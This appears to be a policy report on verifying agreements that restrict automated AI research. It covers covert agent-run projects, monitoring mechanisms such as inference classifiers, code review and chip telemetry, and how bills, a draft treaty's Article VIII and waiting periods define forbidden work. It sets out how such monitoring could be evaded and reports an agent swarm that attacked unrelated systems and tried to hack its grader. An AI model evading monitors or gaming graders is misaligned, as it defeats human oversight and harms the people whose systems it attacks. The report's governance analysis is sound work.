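| Llama 3 | 529 | 93% |
| GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff) | 287 | 76% |
| Agent-run project | 20 | 10% |
| Agent-run project | 5 | 2% |

The real difference is probably larger, because a project that needs only five people can choose the five most loyal. The leading companies have been adding staff while they automate, so agents have not yet shrunk their teams. But a covert project, one that hides prohibited AI development from the authorities, has much more reason to keep its staff small.

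Information about a project also gets out through its human researchers, who change jobs, publish papers, confide in colleagues and sometimes regret what they are doing. AI agents leave plenty of records, possibly more than people do, but whoever runs the project controls those records and can delete them.

Even the people who remain may not know what the agents did. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for possible harm, and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this review covers at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Engineers also see some of their own agents' work, but they may soon see less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described steps in a company's adoption of AI and placed Anthropic "on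 step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents. An employee at such a company could truthfully tell an inspector that they knew of no restricted research even though agents were doing some, so lie detection would not help.

Finally, people take years to train, so a list of experts changes slowly. Recruiting them for a covert project may also attract attention. Adding another AI agent requires no recruitment, and tracking employment reveals little about someone who has an ordinary job and runs agents at home.

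*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring that automated engineers refuse to help with violations and try to report any they find. People could remove this behavior from a model, but those who did might then report the violation. This safeguard is weaker if one skilled person can remove the behavior alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that training models like those of 2024 to refuse to violate international agreements is probably feasible after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult with more capable models.

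It is also unclear what an agent should be allowed to report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2026) argues that regulators need to decide this and how to protect the people who build such systems. Under an arms treaty, a false alarm from an agent could start a dispute between governments.

### Why a covert project would need only compute

Scher concludes that most AI research needs both experts and compute until models become good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed." If so, checks on people would then stop helping to catch covert projects. Suppose that, while experts are still needed, checks on people would expose 70% of covert projects and checks on chips would independently expose 50%. The share of projects that escape would rise from 15% with both kinds of check to 50% with checks on chips alone.

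The project would also need a copy of a capable model. Scher's list of mechanisms includes keeping such models from spreading, but he doubts company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. Governments could also limit the training of such models.

Current agents have not reached this point, because people still choose the problems and judge the results. Monitoring researchers would therefore still be very useful under a treaty signed now. That could change within a few years. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

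Scher regards the hardest problem as secret data centers, whose chips could run both the agents and the experiments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site can be before the authorities are likely to miss it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building, and a power draw of about 10 megawatts |
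| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and deliberate concealment could hide larger ones too. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. Still, many chips could be hidden. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

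The example above treated checks on people and checks on chips as independent, but authorities partly rely on people to find hidden chips. A smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer sales records and building permits. A project that replaces its researchers with agents therefore has fewer people who might reveal where its chips are.

### Checks aimed at machines

Scher's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Eight target covert projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. About a third act directly on people. These include whistleblower programs, interviews, polygraphs, sting operations that offer researchers jobs on fake covert projects, and secure offices that ban personal devices. Others examine code, models or chips, so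 they can still work when no person did the research.

| Mechanism | What the authorities examine | Main weakness when agents do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | There are few insiders |
| Interviews | Researchers' accounts of their work | Staff may not know what the agents did |
| Signed statements of compliance | Statements from several employees in different divisions | Staff may sign in good faith and be wrong |
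| Employee-monitoring software | Activity on work devices | Much of the work happens on servers |
| AI-assisted code review | All code at declared organizations | The reviewing model may miss violations or be easy to fool |
| Classifiers on inference | Prompts, tool use and model outputs | Agents or users can disguise the work |
| Review of training for new methods | The code for training runs on monitored clusters | Secret clusters can still use the methods |
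| Lists of approved models | Which model a chip is running | Chips cannot yet reliably prove this |

AI-assisted code review would screen production code, research code and possibly experiment logs, and flag only possible violations for inspectors, such as a new training algorithm. It could keep up with the volume of code that agents write, which human auditors could not. But inspectors would have to confirm that all code went through the review, and that the reviewing model was competent and not sabotaging the process. That is hard to establish. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

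Classifiers would check what models read and write during inference for signs of AI research. Many companies already use classifiers to detect other prohibited uses, and Scher expects adding AI research to be fairly easy. He thinks it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers covered everything.

Reviewing training runs for new methods is the form of monitoring that would weaken least if AI systems did the research. Suppose a group with a small secret cluster discovers a better training method. To get the full benefit, it needs a large training run, and the clusters big enough for that are probably monitored. Inspectors there would check whether every method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to the most capable models. Whether a person or an agent had discovered the method wouldn't matter, because the inspectors would be looking for the method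 itself. The group could still train any model that fits on its secret cluster, and those models would become more capable each year as software improved.

Lists could restrict which models a chip may run. A blocklist would ban models known to be dangerous, but it is hard to prove that a model left off the list cannot do AI research, so Scher favors a list of approved models. Companies could try to make models safe enough for approval by removing research skills or training the models to refuse such work, though neither method is robust yet. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

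Inspectors could also try to infer from the outside what chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. The method needs no access to code, data or model parameters and does not slow the chip down, whereas an earlier proposal made programs 13 to 54 times slower. It could help enforce a ban on training, but it would help much less against research agents, because an agent thinking about a new optimizer is running inference, and its readings would probably look much like those from a chatbot answering customers.

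A more serious limit, which Scher states repeatedly, is that all of these chip checks cover only monitored chips. This matters a great deal for inference, because an agent needs few chips to run, but less for large training runs, which need large clusters. Classifiers would give high confidence only if authorities monitored virtually every relevant cluster. Code review similarly covers only organizations that have declared themselves.

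### The people who would still know

A covert project would still need some people even if AI systems did the research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that organizations would need leaders, workers to build and maintain data centers, and perhaps people to oversee the AI systems. Someone would also have to buy the chips and pay for the electricity.

Most of these people are not AI researchers, so authorities that watched only researchers would miss them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues extends whistleblower protection to suppliers, contractors and public officials. An electrician may not know what a hidden cluster is computing, but can report that it exists. The treaty's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. However, the council must decide by consensus, so the United States or China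 could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to short-notice inspections that the host country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

Agents could also improve verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI auditors might examine a company's secrets and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. It is unclear when such auditors will be reliable enough for rival governments to trust.

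### Legal objections to monitoring people and machines

Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. In the United States, much of the legal difficulty comes from the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a law that would classify AI research as secret. Such a law would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks publication in advance. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

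First Amendment protection depends on who is communicating with whom. In the 1990s an academic named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to share his encryption program, and a district court agreed that the rule restrained his speech. The appeals court did not accept that object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, is speech. The government later withdrew, so the case does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not a model's parameters. They also think courts are unlikely to give models speech rights of their own.

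A government could therefore probably restrict what an agent does on a company's chips more easily than what a scientist publishes. The distinction is less clear when a person uses an agent to write, because Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people say through a model. A researcher could claim that an agent's paper was their own speech. Mark and Scher's analysis covers only free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection. Monitoring software on researchers' devices would raise separate questions about searches and privacy, and other countries have different laws.

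### Surveillance, abuse and safeguards

A system for tracking researchers could stay in place after it is no longer needed. Scher warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or wider surveillance, and that the information collected could leak. The risk varies widely, from a whistleblower hotline, which intrudes on almost nobody, to monitoring software that could record everything a scientist does on their computer.

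Scher lists research into better lie detectors as one of his mechanisms, arguing that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, however, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing the technology because it could be abused. That caution seems justified, because a lie detector that worked on AI researchers would also work on dissidents, and automating research would make it less useful for detecting covert work.

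The proposed safeguards mostly divide power or limit what inspectors learn. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Interviewers could keep to a narrow set of agreed questions. Automated tools could report only possible violations and bring in a person only when necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting monitoring to large-scale computing. That limit protects privacy best, but small clusters would also need monitoring once they can run capable agents.

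Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, since others would see no benefit to justify the surveillance.

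Monitoring machines instead of researchers would still leave a privacy problem. The chips that could run research agents also serve ordinary customers, so classifiers on all inference would process private conversations as well as research. Companies already do some of this monitoring on their own services. Under a treaty, a foreign government would need proof that the classifiers had examined everything, without getting access to the conversations, and nobody has yet built a system that can reliably provide that proof.

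## How could a law or treaty define the automated research it forbids?

Even inspectors who can read all of a developer's code need a rule for deciding which code breaks the law. Such a rule is hard to write because forbidden research and ordinary work use the same scripts, agents and chips. Suppose an AI agent writes a script that trains two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compares them. A capabilities team could use the script to find text that makes the next model stronger, a safety team could use it to check that removing instructions for making nerve agents does not damage the model in other ways, and a small company could use it to improve a spam filter.

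A law has to define automated research by something besides its code. It can use the result, such as a model above some level of ability, or the method, such as a new training algorithm. It can also use the purpose of the research, or how much of the work AI systems do without people. Most real proposals mix these approaches.

The best definition depends on the law's purpose. Software improvements weaken a cap on chips whether a person or an agent finds them, so a law that protects the cap has no reason to distinguish between human and automated research. But the distinction is necessary in a law meant to keep people in control of AI development.

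### Defining the research by its result

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would ban a result, artificial superintelligence. The sponsors announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

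*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. The act would ban developing or deploying either kind. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

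The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The summary does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the pause would stop research agents from working on ordinary models. The release and the summary also differ on systems that can subvert a shutdown command. The release includes them in the ban, but under the summary the agency would only supervise the removal of that ability.

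Matching people is a low bar for superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman is right, a product already on sale may meet the bill's definition, and the new agency would have to supervise its destruction. Others could reply that Astra still fails at much open-ended research. Developers facing 20 years in prison would want this question settled before they train a model.

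Lawyers have objected to defining a ban by its outcome because a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and nobody can be sure that a system meets such a definition until somebody has built it. Arms treaties usually avoid this problem by limiting things inspectors can count. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives several examples. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each country had to scrap.

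The *Tentative Draft* is another version of the treaty by Scher and colleagues, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorization and exceeds the treaty's training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to measure FLOP. But the presumption does not cover research that stays under the limits, and that research gradually weakens a compute cap.

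### Defining it by method: Article VIII

To cover that research, both versions of the treaty include an Article VIII, which lists the kinds of work that count as restricted. The book version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, has five categories:

1. Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would improve the models' capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".
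2. Training methods that spread the work over many sites, or that suit consumer hardware.
3. Research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research agents work mostly on the methods used to create frontier models. An earlier article defines these methods broadly, including model architectures, optimizers, the selection and generation of training data, ways of dividing a run among chips, training algorithms and post-training. The definition excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. It would therefore not cover better scaffolding, even though scaffolding can make a model much more capable, including at research.

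The phrase about efficiency covers a lot of routine work because it sets no minimum improvement. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would count, as would a slightly better filter for duplicate web pages or a fix that keeps training jobs from stalling. So would every faster optimizer found in the NanoGPT speedrun, since developers of large models use optimizers too. The article's opening clause says it aims to prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, and a sympathetic official could use that to interpret the list narrowly. However, the article restricts research that meets any one of the five conditions, and the treaty never defines a frontier model.

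The ban on research outside machine learning is even wider. Classical AI includes many ordinary programs, so a literal reading of the ban could cover work on SAT solvers. Its purpose is still reasonable, because some other approach might need so little compute that limits on chips would not matter.

### The narrower version

Scher and colleagues' version of Article VIII avoids much of this. It covers improved training methods only if they would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed to get there. It covers decentralized training only if the method would let somebody build superintelligence outside monitored sites, or if its designers meant it to evade the compute limits. It also drops the separate category for other kinds of AI, but keeps the power to restrict them if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

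The adverbs create a different problem, because small improvements add up. Most of the speedrun records in 2025 cut the training time by less than 3%, and no official would call such a cut dramatic. Yet about 36 cuts of 3% reduce training time to a third, which is a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues want to stop. Agents are especially good at finding many small gains in a row, because a program can score each one. A drafter could fix this by judging a developer's total gain over a year, but the treaty's authorities would then need a reliable way to measure it.

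Neither version mentions research agents. Both apply to research by any entity in a country, so a company would be responsible for what its agents did. They also forbid anyone to assist banned research by hosting, publishing or teaching it, or by supplying controlled tools. A company that sold access to a capable research agent might break that rule if a customer used the agent for banned work.

### Who decides what is banned

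An office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review, and they would have to prevent banned research. The text gives no criteria for the sorting and no examples of either class. A better data filter could fall into either one, so a researcher working on it could face some paperwork or be punished.

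The division could also answer questions about the boundaries and change them. The book version lets the director-general change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, under the same 30-day rule that applies to the compute limits. Neither the United States nor China has a veto in that version, because the 15-member Executive Council decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours.

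Some power of this kind is necessary, since nobody can list in advance the methods that researchers will invent. But it would let an office that is open to lobbying decide what the treaty forbids. Companies and researchers could ask the division to change the definition, mostly to loosen it. The division also could not keep up if it ruled on individual requests, since one pair of agents ran about 10,000 experiments on the speedrun in two weeks. It would have to issue general rules, and an agent could look for methods just outside them.

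Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data about making nuclear weapons or producing fissionable material unless a commission released it, so a private inventor could create restricted data without meaning to. Scher and colleagues compare their Research Controls division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about nuclear secrets. Congress passed a new act in 1954 because a civilian nuclear industry could not develop without access to some of the data. The civilian AI industry is already very large, so demands for exceptions would start at once.

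Cryptography is a less encouraging example. The State Department classified it as a defense article and used arms regulations to hold back its private development until 1996. Ordinary businesses needed encryption, and a definition based on method could not distinguish their products from those used by spies.

The treaty's drafters acknowledge that they have left much unsettled. The introduction to the book version says they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. It calls the numbers best guesses and leaves most details to annexes that are not fully written. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning broad categories of research is hard when the know-how is already spread across private companies. In an online discussion of the paper, one drafter wrote that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII, and was likely to spend a couple of months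 on the problem.

### Defining it by purpose

The paper version adds a test that depends partly on the purpose of the research. It permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities.

A definition that exempts specific applications could miss work like the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a reviewer at the time could reasonably have classed it as a specific application. The qualification about general abilities would have covered it only if someone had foreseen its uses outside translation.

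One suggestion from the online discussion was to ban any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into another field. This rule would have covered the transformer, but only after someone had tried it in another field. The rule would also cover a good duplicate filter, which works on almost any text.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a purpose test workable by tying it to amounts. It allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry and medicine, provided that their types and quantities fit those purposes. An inspector who finds tons of a chemical in a laboratory that claims to need grams can reject the claim. The amount of compute is a weaker check on AI research. A company that says it is building a model to read X-rays should not need 50,000 chips, but developing a useful general method may take only eight, so a small number of chips would not confirm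 the company's stated purpose.

Agents could make purposes easier to prove, because somebody has to tell an agent what to do and the instruction usually stays in a log, whereas a scientist's intention is private. But a company that knew inspectors would read the logs could ask its agents to make a run use less compute without mentioning why. An agent with innocent instructions could also make a general discovery by accident. The treaty would require each country to provide a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, but this works only if a person notices what the agent has found.

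### Defining it by how much people do

Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would forbid recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that alters its basic goals, its containment or its shutdown controls without human direction. Developers could resume such work only once the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved it. These details come from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC, described in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. On September 29, 2026, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill and had not made its text public.

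The ban on changing shutdown controls is fairly clear, because an auditor could check whether a model had altered a particular file or setting. Recursive self-improvement is much harder to define. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called it a spectrum, and Anthropic's own use of Claude illustrates this. In less than two years, Claude went from writing a few percent of the company's code to writing over 90%. Anthropic was using Claude to improve Claude throughout, and recursive self-improvement did not begin on any particular day.

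A law would have to choose a point on that spectrum. It could forbid agents to write training code, but almost every engineer at the leading companies now uses them for that. It could forbid agents to choose which experiments to run or to decide what goes into the next model, but companies could comply with either rule by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends. At Anthropic, people already review only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that monitors flag, so approval alone would not show that anyone had understood the work.

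The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would measure how automated AI research is, but would not set a level of automation to forbid. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the bill, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

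The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, to track how well AI systems can develop later AI models on their own. Federal tests before a model's release would have to cover that ability. Evaluators who work with a company under a testing agreement could ask for its internal figures, including estimates of how much work it completed without human review and how it made those estimates. The sponsors' list of what the bill would do contains no ban. Measuring unreviewed work is more practical than deciding whether a model "self-improves", because a company can count the code changes that no person read, though the count would not show how carefully people read the others.

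California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on December 7, raises the definitional problem in a different form. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of compute that the biggest developers could use for such self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. Lawmakers described their wider package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026).

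Capping the share of compute used for capabilities work requires someone to classify every chip-hour. Developers would publish monthly reports that separate safety work from capabilities work, and independent evaluators would check them. A company near its limit would have a strong incentive to describe the two-model comparison at the start of this section as safety work.

### Five cases

The table shows how five of the proposals differ by applying them to the same five agents. "Restricted" means the treaty's agency would class the work as either controlled or banned. The column for Sanders and Casar covers only their permanent ban, since the scope of their pause is unknown.

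| What the agent does | Sanders and Casar | Article VIII, book version | Article VIII, paper version | Khanna | Monitoring Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up a chip routine | Allowed | Restricted if used in training | Allowed unless the saving is dramatic | Unclear | Measured |
| Filters training data | Allowed | Restricted if the filter is an improvement | Allowed unless the gain is large | Unclear | Measured |
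| Tunes a training recipe | Allowed | Restricted | Depends on the gain | Unclear | Measured |
| Builds an interpretability tool | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly measured |
| Trains a successor unaided | Banned if either model reaches the human level | Restricted only if the method improves | Restricted only if the method improves greatly | Banned | Measured |

The book version's provisions conflict on the chip routine. If an agent speeds up a routine that only serves finished models to customers, Article VIII's mention of the efficiency of deployment and use suggests that the work is restricted. But the definition of training methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, and serving a model does not change them. An official could defend either reading. The choice matters because more efficient inference allows more agents to run on the same chips.

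Khanna's ban is just as hard to apply here. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models, sped up Gemini's training by 1%, and people decided whether to adopt the result. This is self-improvement, since a model improved its own line of models, but it is trivial. A bill that banned it would also ban much ordinary engineering, while a bill that allowed it would need to limit how many such steps a company could take.

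Whether data filtering is restricted depends on whether the filter is new. An agent that runs a published filter over new text is using an existing method, which Article VIII does not restrict. If a second agent adjusts the filter and the next model learns faster, the book version restricts that work. Yet the first agent may improve the model more. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text helped more than better recipes, and a developer can get much of that gain by applying known techniques carefully.

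The two versions of Article VIII differ most on recipe tuning. The book version would restrict work like Claude Code's 2% improvement on the speedrun's optimizer track, but the paper version would not. Some definitions also depend on which model is being trained. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train Luna, a smaller model. That is AI doing AI research, but Luna is probably not a "more capable successor", so the California definition might not cover it. The definition would cover Sol using the same techniques on the next large model.

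The proposals agree most about the interpretability tool, which helps people see what happens inside a model. The tool does not make the model more capable, and the treaty's agency would accept voluntary contributions for interpretability research. But if the tool shows that a model learns nothing from a tenth of its training text, the developer can drop that text and train with less compute. That use would be restricted, even though building the tool was permitted. A law that exempted safety research by purpose would have to say whether the exemption covered such uses.

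People worry most about an agent that trains a successor unaided, but Article VIII does not necessarily cover this case. The article restricts improvements to methods, so an agent that used a published recipe unchanged would be subject only to the treaty's compute limits. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. A model trained from scratch with that little compute would be weak at today's efficiency, but the treaty treats further training of an existing model as post-training, and small post-training runs need no approval either. An agent could therefore fine-tune a copy of itself with a known method, judge the result and repeat without violating Article VIII, and each run would be legal on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor.

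The Sanders–Casar ban could also miss this agent if neither the agent nor its successor matched people across a broad range of tasks. Khanna's bill would ban the agent, but would let a company do the same training with enough human involvement to fall outside the bill's definition. A drafter who wanted to protect a compute cap and also prevent unsupervised successors would need at least two rules, one covering improvements no matter who makes them and another covering training runs that no person directs, even if they contain nothing new.

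## What limits on companies' internal use of research agents have been proposed?

An agent that trained its own successor would probably do so inside a company, before the public knew about either model. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 therefore cover developers' use of unreleased models. The most prominent would require developers to wait a fixed time before using a new model for research.

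### Rules on public release do not reach research agents

Many AI safety rules take effect when a developer sells or publishes a model. That makes sense for preventing misuse by hackers, who need access to the model. But a developer can run thousands of copies of its own model as researchers and use their findings to train the next model, without ever releasing the first one.

In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's research staff were already using a version of the model in March, when they reported a fourfold gain in output.

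Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of all new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause keeps stronger models away from criminals, but the company's own agents can still use them.

### What laws and company rules already require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law does not let the state block internal use.

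The EU's AI Act places weaker limits on internal use. According to one of its recitals, the Act's obligations for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Developers could argue that research agents fit this description, though a regulator could reply that the agents' work ends up in products.

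Companies have also set rules for themselves. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to halt further development if a model could fully automate AI research, until the company had defined adequate safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers write these frameworks and can revise them.

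Anthropic reached a threshold of this kind in autumn 2026. Constantin reports that the company said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own definition of a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced its waiting period a few weeks later.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals of any company leader. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

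He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous agents behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

The September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of AI. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

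*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a more general power to pace the frontier. Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

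### The waiting period

The part of the proposal aimed most directly at research agents is the speed limit, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

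The rule is more practical than the bills that define self-improvement by how much of the work people do, because it depends on which model did the work, and a computer log can record that. A company could keep using its older models for everything, including research.

During the wait, the ban covers only the new model's work on capabilities, and nothing in the quoted passage stops a company from selling the model.

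Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei proposed, to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the 14-day period might get longer.

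California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, if it passed, would make a waiting period a legal duty in at least one state.

### How much time a wait buys

A 60-day wait does not delay AI progress by 60 days per model, because the company's older agents keep working. The loss depends on how much better the new model is:

time lost per generation = W × (1 − old pace / new pace)

W is the length of the wait, and the paces are the speeds of research with the old and new models. If the new model doubles the pace, a 60-day wait sets research back 30 days, because the new agents would have done the same work in half the time. If it makes research only 10% faster, the same wait sets research back about 5 days.

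Suppose a company's first agents need 240 days to produce a successor, and each generation of agents works twice as fast as the one before. Ignoring the time it takes to train each model, the successors arrive on these days:

| Successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 360 | 367 | 390 |
| Fourth | 450 | 471 | 540 |
| Sixth | 473 | 508 | 600 |
| Eighth | 478 | 522 | 630 |

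The delay grows with each generation. Without a wait, this imaginary company would go through infinitely many generations by day 480. The wait prevents this by setting a minimum length for each round, as in Ord's analysis. But even with the 60-day wait, a new generation still arrives every 15 days around day 600, so the rule slows an explosion but doesn't prevent it. The example also assumes that every generation doubles the pace. If a shortage of compute for experiments slowed research, the wait would matter less because there would be less acceleration to slow.

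### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, ran Amodei's proposals through its own, much more detailed model. Lifland (2026) reported the results on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimating how long the proposals would delay two milestones. The first is an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which would fully automate the field, and the second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

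A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Rule | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

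As in the simple example, the delay grows as AI takes over more of the research. The two sets of estimates agree closely, but they come from the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements without triggering a wait. The estimates for 14 days assume that Anthropic's rule stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. All of the AI Futures figures are medians of wide distributions. They also depend on r, which measures how strongly AI research feeds back on itself and for which estimates vary widely. If r is low, progress accelerates less and the same wait gains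 less time, though it would also be less necessary.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use whatever the company's staff and agents discover. In an earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland called such a buildup of unused improvements a "software overhang", which could cause a burst of progress when training resumes.

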